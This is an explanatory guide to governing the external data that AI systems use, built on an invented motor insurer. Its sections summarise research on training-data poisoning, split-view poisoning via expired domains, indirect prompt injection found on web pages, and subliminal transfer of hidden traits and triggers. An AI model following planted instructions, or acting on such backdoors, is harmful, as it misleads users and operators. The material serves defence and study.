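# Governing the external data that AI systems depend on: provenance, versions, write access and changes

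## What counts as an external data source, and how it can fail

AI systems depend on data both during development and after release. Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text. They, or a company that buys the model, may then fine-tune it on a smaller collection, connect it to a store of documents, and let it search the web or a supplier's data feed. Much of this data belongs to outside parties. The curators of a public dataset, the vendor of a price list and the owner of a web page can correct, rearrange, delete or falsify what they publish, often without telling the people whose systems use it.

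A data source is external to an AI system if someone outside the system's own team can change the source's content, no matter who owns the server. A company's staff wiki is external to the team that runs the company's chatbot, because hundreds of colleagues can edit it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) similarly counts web crawls, third-party feeds and internal company systems as dependencies, whose "availability, format, and content may change without notice".

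### The insurer example

The running example is an invented motor insurer whose claims handlers use an AI assistant. A handler gives the assistant photographs of a damaged car and asks what the repair should cost or whether the policy covers it, and the assistant drafts an answer. The insurer licensed the underlying model from an outside developer and then adapted it. The quantities in the example are round numbers for illustration.

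| Source | Size | Use | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset of image links with captions | 3 million links | Fine-tuning the model to read photographs | The curators of the list, and whoever controls the server behind each link |
| Vendor's parts-price table | 200,000 rows, new every night | Looking up the cost of a part | The vendor, and the manufacturers who supply its prices |
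| Internal wiki | 40,000 pages | Retrieval of claims rules and policy wording | Staff across the company |
| Live web pages | No fixed size | Reading recall notices and repair guides at query time | Each site's owner, and anyone who can post there |

### Four points of entry

In training, software adjusts a model's numerical parameters a little for each batch of text or images. The model doesn't keep each document as a separate record that somebody could later find and delete. A bad item therefore keeps whatever effect it had for as long as anyone uses the model, and possibly longer, since developers build later models from earlier ones. The insurer inherits this risk from its model's developer and can do little about it except ask what the training data contained.

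In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places or alters data so that a model trained on it, or a system that retrieves it, misbehaves. The attacker does not need to break into the developer's computers, because putting the data on a web page that the developer's crawler will collect can be enough.

Research has not settled how long the effect lasts. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that control of 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant behaviour that outlasted the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. This held for every attack tested except jailbreaking, which aims to make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), however, further training on simulated safety data cut the success rate of a planted behaviour to near zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter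 version of Pythia, an open model. That model is small by current standards, and the paper cites earlier work in which this remedy worked best on smaller models. Later training may remove the effect of a poisoned item, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

Withdrawing data from a trained model is harder still. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal that leaves the model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. They say that exact equivalence is rarely attainable for large models. Much of what is called unlearning only suppresses certain answers, and a paraphrased question or a little extra training can bring the content back. Retraining from scratch does remove the data, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it computationally infeasible in most cases.

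Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A bad item affects the parameters here too, and its effect lasts until someone replaces the fine-tuned model, but this can be easier than repeating the original training. One common method, LoRA, freezes the original model and stores everything newly learned in a small separate file, the adapter. If the insurer finds that some of its 3 million captions are wrong, it can discard the adapter, clean the captions and train a new adapter on the same original. It cannot remove the effect of a single caption from the existing adapter. An operator whose fine-tuning changed all the parameters can start again from the earlier model only if it kept a copy.

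A retrieval corpus is the set of documents, and the index built from them, that a deployed system searches to answer questions. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the system finds the passages with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model. A bad wiki page can mislead the model whenever the system retrieves its passages, until they are removed from the index.

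Such a page can be withdrawn if somebody removes it from the right place. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted synthetic records from five vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings, and in 270 trials no deleted record came back among the top 40 results. *Ghost Echoes*, their paper, also reports that the remaining results shift after a deletion, which it interprets as a lingering influence of the deleted record. The evidence for that is weak, because the researchers compared deleting the top result, which always lets another record move up, with deleting a record that was not among the results. They also deleted the records from the index itself, whereas deleting the original document may leave the index unchanged. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* states that its indexing software does not track deletions at the source. The operator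 has to set up a deletion policy before the first run. Documents deleted before the policy existed stay in the index even if the operator adds the policy later, and Microsoft then suggests building a new index.

A leftover page does most harm when the index also holds a newer version. Suppose the insurer extends the deadline for reporting a claim from 30 days to 60, and the old page stays in the index. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same figures to argue that both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline, so ordinary retrieval cannot identify the one in force. The paper also cites VersionRAG, an earlier system that tracks document versions. It answered 90% of the questions in a test on changing documents, against 58% for plain retrieval.

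In a live read, the assistant opens a web page, queries a feed or calls a tool when it receives a question, and the result goes straight into the model's input. In principle, a bad item lasts only as long as it stays in the source. A wrong price in the parts table disappears when the next correct table arrives, but customers still have any estimates already sent to them. The insurer can't withdraw a web page that belongs to someone else, so it can only stop reading the site.

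In practice, live material lasts longer than this suggests. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues collected web pages in October 2025 that contained planted instructions for AI systems, then looked up archived copies from a year earlier. Of the copies they could retrieve, 65.8% already contained such instructions. The system may also keep what it reads. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes how poisoned content that enters memory in one ordinary session can take effect much later, after the attacker has gone. If the claims assistant saves a summary of a web page to the claim file, blocking the website will not remove the summary.

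### Tampering, error and silent change

Indirect prompt injection is the clearest case of deliberate tampering with live material. An attacker hides text in content that an application retrieves, and the language model follows that text as if it were an instruction. This works because the application joins the developer's instructions and the outside text into a single input, with no reliable boundary between them. Khodayari and his co-authors found one site with 540 pages labelled as the authoritative source on their subject, with instructions for any AI reader to trust no other source.

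The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 12,000 confirmed injections on some 9,700 pages, or roughly one page in 120,000. This is a minimum, because the search caught only known phrasings, mostly in English. Motives varied, and about 4,000 of all the injections in the study were attempts by sites to protect their own content from AI systems. The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise affected pages. When given a page as plain text, small models followed the injected instructions in 8% of runs, and the other groups of models did so in 2.4% to 3.4%. Rates were lower when the models received the page's full code, which shows that a passage is hidden, but part of the drop occurred because long pages exceeded some models' input limits and those models produced no usable answer.

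Errors can enter a data source without an attacker. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two articles from the 1950s, in which scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase appeared decades later in Iranian papers, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave several models the opening words of the original passages. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think it most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out text that contains the phrase would be simple, but it would also remove every article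 that explains the mistake.

A source can also change its format or meaning without notice, even though each value may be correct on its own terms. Galvin (2025), in *Trump officials 'secretly' changed US health data in 'gender ideology' crackdown*, reported on an analysis of 232 US government health datasets that agencies had edited between late January and late March 2025. The agencies had substantially altered about half of the datasets and acknowledged changes in only 15. In 106 datasets, they had changed the word "gender" to "sex". The analysts could not tell whether the numbers had changed too, but they argued that changing the label alone matters because some people answer the two questions differently. The agencies made these edits on purpose, but to their own data, so checking that a file came from the agency would not have revealed a problem.

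The insurer could face a more ordinary version of the same problem if its parts vendor started including tax in its prices one night. All 200,000 rows would arrive on time, in the right columns and with believable figures, but every estimate would be too high.

A claims handler cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which of these has happened. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand bodies, gives the rule of thumb that a slow decline in a model's performance suggests drift, an ordinary shift in the incoming data, while an abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. The guidance's first example of drift does not fit this rule well. If a supplier switches a column from miles to kilometres, every value jumps at once without any attack, so a sudden jump is worth investigating but is only weak evidence of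 sabotage.

### Why a data source is unlike a software package

Programmers have long relied on code written by strangers, which they get in versioned bundles called packages. Under the rules of a well-run package registry, a publisher cannot alter release 2.4.1 after issuing it and must issue any correction as 2.4.2. A project's lockfile records the exact release of every package in use, including the packages that those packages need. Two people with the same lockfile get the same code, and either can go back to last month's code.

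Most data sources do not signal when their data changes. A vendor revises its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service changes how it removes duplicates, and the new data arrives under the old name and address. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this as a change without a "version event", meaning that nothing on the receiving side detects that the data is new. Mismatched software tends to stop with an error message, but an AI system given altered data may keep running and return plausible answers.

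The same paper shows how missing records make it hard to trace which systems depend on a dataset. Software projects declare their dependencies, so it was possible to count the 11,508 packages that 48 open-source AI projects depend on. But nobody could draw up a full list of the image generators derived from LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion items in which the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material.

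Version numbers help users find out whether they installed a compromised release, though they do not stop attackers from publishing one. Early in 2026, attackers published a release of LiteLLM, a widely used AI software package, that stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran it. Users can search their lockfiles for that release's number. An operator that relies on an unversioned data source may have nothing to search for if the source changes for a few days.

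Operators can supply part of what is missing by keeping snapshots, which are copies of a source at one moment that nobody alters afterwards. A snapshot serves as the fixed release that the publisher never issued. The insurer, for example, could keep each night's price table and return to Tuesday's if Wednesday's proves wrong.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The insurer can recompute it to confirm that a stored table is still the one it received. The hash carries no information about who produced the prices or whether they are right.

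A digital signature is a code that shows who vouched for a file and that the file has not changed since. For example, a vendor can sign a price table with a private key, which it keeps secret, and an insurer can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature does not show that the prices are correct.

A manifest is a file that lists the items of a dataset with their hashes. For the public image dataset, it would pair each of the 3 million links with the hash of the picture the curators saw. The insurer's download software could then reject any picture that somebody has swapped since. Swapping pictures in this way is known as split-view poisoning.

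Live web pages fall largely outside these measures. The insurer can keep a snapshot of what the assistant read, which helps afterwards, but the insurer has no approved copy to compare the page with when the assistant reads it. Legitimate pages change all the time, so a changed hash doesn't indicate tampering. The NSA likewise notes that datasets crawled from the web have no curated original to hash. It advises organisations that cannot check such data themselves not to use it until some infrastructure for trust exists.

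## Listing the sources and recording where the data came from

Snapshots, hashes and manifests only help with sources the operator knows about, so the work starts with a source register, which lists every external source and the facts that determine how far the system should rely on it. The insurer has four sources, so a spreadsheet is enough. Finding sources is harder than recording them, because a developer can connect an assistant to a new feed with a few lines of code. The insurer can find unlisted sources by checking its network logs for addresses that the assistant contacted but that are missing from the register.

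### The source register

Each entry names the owner, which is the party that publishes the source, and one person at the insurer who is responsible for it. The licence field states what the insurer may do with the data, since a licence that lets it show an extract to a customer might not let it train a model. The list of writers should include indirect ones, such as manufacturers who send their prices to the vendor. The update pattern helps staff spot unusual events, such as a nightly table arriving twice in one day. Another field states whether the insurer can pin the source, that is, make the assistant use one named snapshot until someone approves another. The last field limits what the system may do with the data.

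| Field | Image dataset | Parts prices | Wiki | Live web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A university research group | The vendor | The insurer's operations department | Each site's owner |
| Responsible person at the insurer | Head of model development | Head of repairs | Head of claims | Head of claims |
| Licence | Open licence for the captions; each picture has its own terms | Contract for internal use, no resale | Company property, with some extracts from repair manuals | Each site's terms, often unstated |
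| Who can write | The curators, and whoever controls a linked server | The vendor, and manufacturers through the vendor | Any employee with an account | The site's owner, and visitors where the site accepts posts |
| Update pattern | List: twice a year. Pictures: at any time | Every night | About 60 edits a day | Unpredictable |
| Can the insurer pin it? | Yes, once it has downloaded the pictures | Yes, by keeping each night's file | Yes, by exporting the pages | No |
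| What the system may do | Fine-tune on checked copies | Quote prices in estimates | Answer questions about claims rules, with a link to the page | Read and cite, but not save or train |
| Trust tier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A trust tier is a level that fixes which checks a source must pass and what its data may influence. The insurer derives it from two questions:

- Are the people who can change the content all answerable for it?
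- Can the insurer pin the source?

A source with two positive answers goes into tier 1, a source with one goes into tier 2, and a source with none goes into tier 3. The price table is in tier 1 because the contract makes the vendor responsible for the manufacturers' figures as well as its own. The wiki is in tier 2 because someone in marketing can edit the page on claims deadlines. It would move to tier 1 if the insurer let only the claims department edit such pages. The image dataset is in tier 3 while the training software follows the links, and moves to tier 2 when the insurer trains on its own stored copies.

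Tier 1 data may supply figures for customers after routine checks on format and range. Tier 2 data may train the assistant or inform its answers once the insurer has checked each item. The assistant may read and cite tier 3 data but may not store it, learn from it or act on it. The licence does not affect a source's tier, but if it forbids the intended use, the insurer should not use the source at all, however well the data is controlled.

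These tiers measure control, not accuracy. A vendor that starts without notice to include tax in its prices would be in tier 1 before and after the change.

The responsible person should review an entry on a fixed date each year, and sooner if:

- the source gets a new owner or moves to a new host
- the licence or terms of use change
- a new group of people gains the ability to write
- updates stop following the usual pattern
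- the insurer wants to use the data for something new, such as automatic payments based on prices that a claims handler used to check.

A change of owner is easy to overlook because the files stay the same. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the chip maker Nvidia had confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models and datasets. If the insurer gets its image list from Hugging Face, the purchase lets Nvidia set the terms of use and decide how long old versions stay available. The head of model development should read any new terms and make sure the insurer has its own copy of the version in use.

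### Checking the licence field

The licence label on a dataset's download page is often missing or wrong, so copying it is a quick but unreliable way to fill in the licence field. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the origins and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections for fine-tuning. For each dataset, annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on Hugging Face, on GitHub, in the accompanying paper and elsewhere. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, as opposed to the code published with it. They sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require attribution, or require anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, the strictest one counted.

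On GitHub and Hugging Face, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. The annotators' search reduced this to 30%, so in many cases the authors had chosen a licence that the hosting site did not show. Where Hugging Face did show one, 66% of the labels the researchers analysed fell into a different category of use from the licence they traced to the authors, and the label was often more permissive. These figures describe popular fine-tuning datasets in 2023, which experts selected by hand, and may not hold for other kinds of data. The audit also accepted the authors' own statements without verifying them. An author who builds a dataset from other people's text may not have the right to license it, and Mahari and colleagues note that this needs a case-by-case analysis.

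Later audits examined the models and software built from datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 136,890 of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face (7.1%) have their training datasets listed in the site's metadata. It also reports that datasets and models with permissive licences rarely include the full licence text and notices that those licences require. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from datasets to models and on to nearly 140,000 software repositories. Dataset names in the model records were often incomplete, for example missing the organisation's name, so the researchers had to search Hugging Face to identify the datasets.

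The insurer can avoid these problems with a slightly longer entry that records the dataset's full name including the publisher, the address of the licence text, the date on which someone read it, and whether the licence covers the data or only the code. For the image dataset, the entry needs separate lines for the captions and the pictures, since the curators can license their own captions but probably not photographs that belong to thousands of other people. The entry for the model that the insurer licensed also needs a separate line for the training data. If the developer does not disclose that data, the insurer should record this in the register.

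### Following one page into the index

The register describes the wiki as a whole, but a wrong answer usually comes from a particular page. Provenance is the record of where an item of data came from, who produced it and what happened to it afterwards. PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, builds this record from three elements. An entity is a thing in a fixed state, such as one version of a file. An activity, such as a run of a data-cleaning program, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

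PROV connects these elements with named relations. If a cleaning program turns a web page into plain text, the cleaning run "used" the page, the text "was generated by" the run, and the text "was derived from" the page. The run "was associated with" the program and with the employee who started it. When someone edits a wiki page, the new text becomes a new entity derived from the old one, so a record about revision 14 stays true after revision 15 appears.

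Suppose a claims manager updates the wiki page to show that the reporting deadline has been extended from 30 days to 60. She adds a footnote saying that policies sold before 2024 keep the old deadline. Her edit creates revision 14, and five things have to happen before the assistant can use it.

| Activity | Uses | Produces | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Revision 14 | A web page file | Page address, revision number, name of the editor, time of export, hash of the file |
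| Cleaning | The web page file | Plain text without menus and formatting | Version and settings of the cleaning program, hash of the text |
| Splitting | The plain text | Six passages | Passage length and overlap, start and end position of each passage |
| Embedding | The six passages | Six embeddings | Name and exact version of the embedding model, hash of each passage |
| Indexing | The six embeddings | Six index entries | Entry numbers, name of the index, time |

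Together these records form a lineage graph, in which every derived item points back to the items that went into it. When a handler asks about a policy from 2022, the assistant answers that the customer has 60 days. The insurer looks up the index entry behind the answer and follows the links back to the passage, the cleaned text and the exported file. The claims manager's footnote is in the exported file but not in the cleaned text, so the cleaning program removed it and she made no mistake. The records also show which other pages went through the same version of the program and may have lost their footnotes too.

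This search works only if the assistant logs which index entries it used for each answer and the insurer keeps the exported file and the cleaned text as well as their hashes. Both requirements are easy to leave out. The text is bound to change between two steps, and a hash would show that it had changed but not what was missing.

Lineage is less precise for a fine-tuned model. The insurer can record which snapshot of 3 million captioned images and which training settings were used to produce an adapter. This record identifies the models that used a bad snapshot, but it does not show which caption caused which behaviour.

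### How much detail to keep

Each record should cover the smallest piece of data that the insurer might have to remove or explain. For the wiki this is the passage, because the assistant retrieves passages. Passage-level records take up little space compared with the embeddings. If each of the 40,000 pages yields five passages and each record takes 500 bytes, the records for all 200,000 passages take 100 megabytes. The embeddings take about eight times as much, assuming each consists of 1,024 four-byte numbers.

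The price table needs less detail. At 500 bytes per record, one record per row per night would come to 73 million records, or 36.5 gigabytes, a year, and nearly all would be for unchanged prices. One record per nightly file makes 365 records a year. The insurer keeps the files anyway, so it can compare them to find out when a price changed. For the image dataset, one record per picture is worthwhile because each picture has its own owner, terms and server. Those 3 million records take 1.5 gigabytes. For live web pages, the natural choice is one record per visit, containing the address, the time and a copy of the text that the assistant received.

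Storing provenance records is usually less work than producing them, because each program in the chain has to pass on the identifiers it receives. If the program that splits pages into passages drops a page's revision number, nobody can trace the passages back to a revision, however good the earlier records are. Keeping records by hand is also slow, and people stop when they are busy. The programs that process the data should therefore write the records as they run.

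### Formats for the record

Organisations can pass this information to one another in several formats. A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. It suits someone deciding whether to use the image dataset, and it leaves room for explanations that do not fit into a form. Mahari and colleagues point out that datasheets are hard to combine when a model trains on many datasets. They propose the Data Provenance Card instead, a summary that software generates from structured records of each dataset's sources, licences and creators.

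Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is meant for software to read. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files with their addresses and hashes and describes the fields inside them, so that a program can load the data without custom code. The insurer's download program could use this file to detect a changed column name or type in the image list.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote its provenance standards for data that businesses supply to each other. The standards cover who issued a dataset, where and how the data originated, and what the recipient may do with it. The insurer's contract with its parts vendor could require this information.

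A bill of materials lists everything that went into a finished product. Software companies use it to find which of their programs contain a vulnerable component. An AI bill of materials adds datasets, models and training settings to the list. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for these. An AI bill of materials is the right format for the assistant as a whole, since a single file can name the licensed model, the adapter, the image snapshot and the software that runs them. But few organisations are ready for it. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software.

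With all of these formats, whoever fills them in can make mistakes or lie. AIBoMGen tries to solve this by having the training platform write the record instead of the developer. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform runs the training, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and produces a signed CycloneDX file. In tests, producing this record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or 231. But the longer runs made more passes over the data, while hashing time depends on how much data there is, so we can't assume it would also take 0.4 seconds for 3 million pictures.

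The restrictions that make the platform reliable also make it less flexible. It accepts only a few approved types of training job because a developer who could run any code on it could also falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) describes a record that continues after training. Signed entries link each dataset to a training run, the run to the model's parameters, and the parameters to the system that customers use. The paper compares this design with SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models), and rates its own design higher on every point. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and involve no measurements. Some of them also seem too harsh. The paper says that SPDX and CycloneDX lack formal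 signing for datasets, but AIBoMGen produces CycloneDX files with a signature that covers the dataset's hash.

Safronov and colleagues also count the detection of data poisoning among TAIBOM's strengths, because a changed dataset no longer matches its hash. But a hash only reveals changes made after someone has recorded it, and a poisoned dataset from the web is more likely to be poisoned already when it is downloaded. They acknowledge that they have not settled how finely to describe parts of a training set, how to sign very large datasets efficiently, or how to withdraw a signed statement about a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned.

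In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX for secure facilities where researchers analyse health records and other sensitive data. They used the bills of materials to rebuild software environments at four sites and reported a 98.7% match with the originals. Their tool also compared the listed components with databases of known security flaws. It found 91.4% of the true matches, and 96.2% of the matches it reported were correct. The time an analyst spent on each validation fell from 110 minutes to 41.

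These results come from controlled tests and replayed workflows, and they are almost entirely about software. Radanliev and colleagues argue that a bill of materials should bind a model to its data through dataset hashes, version numbers and a list of processing steps. However, their example file gives hashes only for the model, the software container and the output. It identifies the cancer dataset behind the model only by name, version and ID number. If someone altered that dataset without changing its version number, the bill of materials would not show the change. An operator who adopts one of these tools should check that it covers data as thoroughly as code.

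### Data that another model wrote

Many datasets now contain text from language models. For example, the curators of the image dataset might have replaced short human captions with longer generated ones. The record should then name the model that wrote them, partly because some developers legally restrict what others may do with their models' output. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a model licensed for commercial use whose training data included OpenAI output that was barred from commercial use.

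Another reason is that a model can pass on its traits through data that appears unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment independently in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave a "teacher" model a standing instruction to love a certain animal or person, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. After discarding anything except correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of these sequences. As a control, they trained a second student on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

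The students then answered questions about their preferences. With Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher was told to favour him named him in about 78%. This was one of the stronger results. Students chose some animals less often after training on number sequences from a teacher told to favour those animals, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

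Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that skills and conditional behaviour can spread in the same way as preferences for animals or politicians, and these would matter more to an insurer. They trained a teacher model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, from which they removed any mention of counting or spelling. A student model trained on these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. A variant of the method raised the result to 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on number sequences from this teacher replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

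A buyer of data should weigh these two experiments differently. In the letter-counting test, the student learned from ordinary text, as it would from a purchased dataset. In the French experiment with a fine-tuned teacher, the student also received the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next words or word fragments, which published datasets do not normally include.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% with no prompt.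 However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a much smaller model. The insurer fine-tunes with an adapter, so neither result rules out the effect in its case.

It matters more whether the teacher and the student come from the same original model. Dubiński and colleagues worked only with such pairs, and they note that in the original study an owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, 14% of students did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

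Looking through the data is unlikely to reveal the problem. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. Scrambling the data may not help either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, and in Pythia, one of their two model families, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more specialised technique that can do better. It approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instruction from the teacher's data, even when training on that data does not change the student. But for now, few buyers will run such an analysis on every dataset, and asking the supplier is simpler.

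The label "synthetic" is too vague, so the record should give the exact name and version of the model that wrote the data, the original model it descends from, any fine-tuning it received, and the instructions it was given. The insurer can then compare that original model with the one it plans to fine-tune. If they differ, the risk seems small on present evidence. If they match, or if the curators do not know which model wrote the captions, the insurer can copy the control from these experiments by training a second adapter on captions from another source and comparing the two adapters' answers, including answers to questions unrelated to cars.

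## Checking that data is unaltered and comes from the stated source

The source register and lineage records contain claims about where data came from, and the insurer still has to test those claims. The image dataset is the hardest of the insurer's four sources to test because its curators do not control the thousands of servers that host the pictures.

### Split-view poisoning

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can tamper with a dataset that is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions. Suppose the curators find a photograph of a red car and add its address and caption to their list. Two years later, the website's owner stops paying for the domain name and it expires. An attacker buys it and sets up a server that returns a different picture at the old address. The list has not changed, so inspecting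 it would not reveal the swap. Anyone who downloads the dataset from then on trains on a picture that the curators never saw. The attacker cannot alter the captions or add links, but does not need to know when anyone will download the data.

To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up every domain name in ten datasets four times, once from each of two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a name as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked which expired names were for sale. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table shows five of the thirteen datasets.

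| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
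| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, cost less than $60 a year. The same share of the insurer's dataset would be 300 pictures. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones are also at risk. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because some links had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect them.

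An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains per dataset, returned an error to every request, and logged each request and its sender. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed pictures. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly rates in the table are a better guide than the total.

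They also tested whether an attacker who controls pictures but not captions can do damage. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains were for sale for $1,000 in total. They then used this copy to train a model that matches images with text. The attack was meant to make the model assign a particular image to a wrong category, and it worked 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag a particular image as indecent, worked more than 90% of the time. The insurer only trains an adapter on top of a finished model, so its own risk could be higher or lower.

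Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. Among Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten pictures, they found one by comparing how the pictures looked, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found two more by comparing the files exactly, but both had only let their registration lapse and still had the same owner. For LAION-400M, they could inspect only a few thousand of the 5.6 million domains. This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked either dataset on a large scale by 2022, but it does not rule out a small attack on LAION-400M.

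The domain measurements are now three to four years old. *LEMoN* (2024), a paper on mislabelled images, has a later figure for the related problem of dead links. It reports that only 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in one version of the DataComp dataset could still be downloaded in November 2024. A dead link does not mean that the domain is for sale, however, since the website may have deleted a single page. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites a count by Infoblox, a security company, of roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered every day in the first half of 2026. The buyers it describes want the old sites' visitors and search ranking, and the article does not connect them with AI training data.

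Some people now try to poison training data in other ways. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service that publishes a feed of poisoned data aimed at language models. The lack of known split-view attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody will try one.

### What hash checking costs

Checking each download against the hashes in the curators' manifest keeps out any file swapped after the curators computed those hashes, provided that the software hashes each file before resizing it.

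Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had matching hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way. Even compressing, cropping or enlarging a picture produces a new file with a new hash. If the same proportions held for the insurer's 3 million links, about 2.6 million would still work but only 1 million would pass the check, so the insurer would discard 1.6 million working pictures to keep out a few bad ones, or possibly none.

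Downloading sooner would help, but perhaps less than expected. By April 2022, five months after LAION-400M was released, 175 million of its images had changed, and by August the number had risen only to 183 million. The researchers compared embeddings because nobody had kept the original files, so these figures are not directly comparable with the hash figures.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of what a picture looks like, designed to stay the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes so that pictures can still be checked after such changes. These hashes can detect that a photograph has been replaced by an advertisement, but they do not stop a capable attacker, who can make small changes to a poisoned picture's pixels until its hash matches the published one. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a cryptographic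 hash such as SHA-256.

As a compromise, an insurer could discard changed pictures only when the domain has been registered again since the list came out. It would probably lose very few, because the search for real attacks in Conceptual Captions found only three domains with more than ten pictures that had both changed files and a new registration date. This rule would stop an attacker who buys expired names, but not one who breaks into a website that still belongs to its original owner. It would suit a dataset whose pictures also go through content checks.

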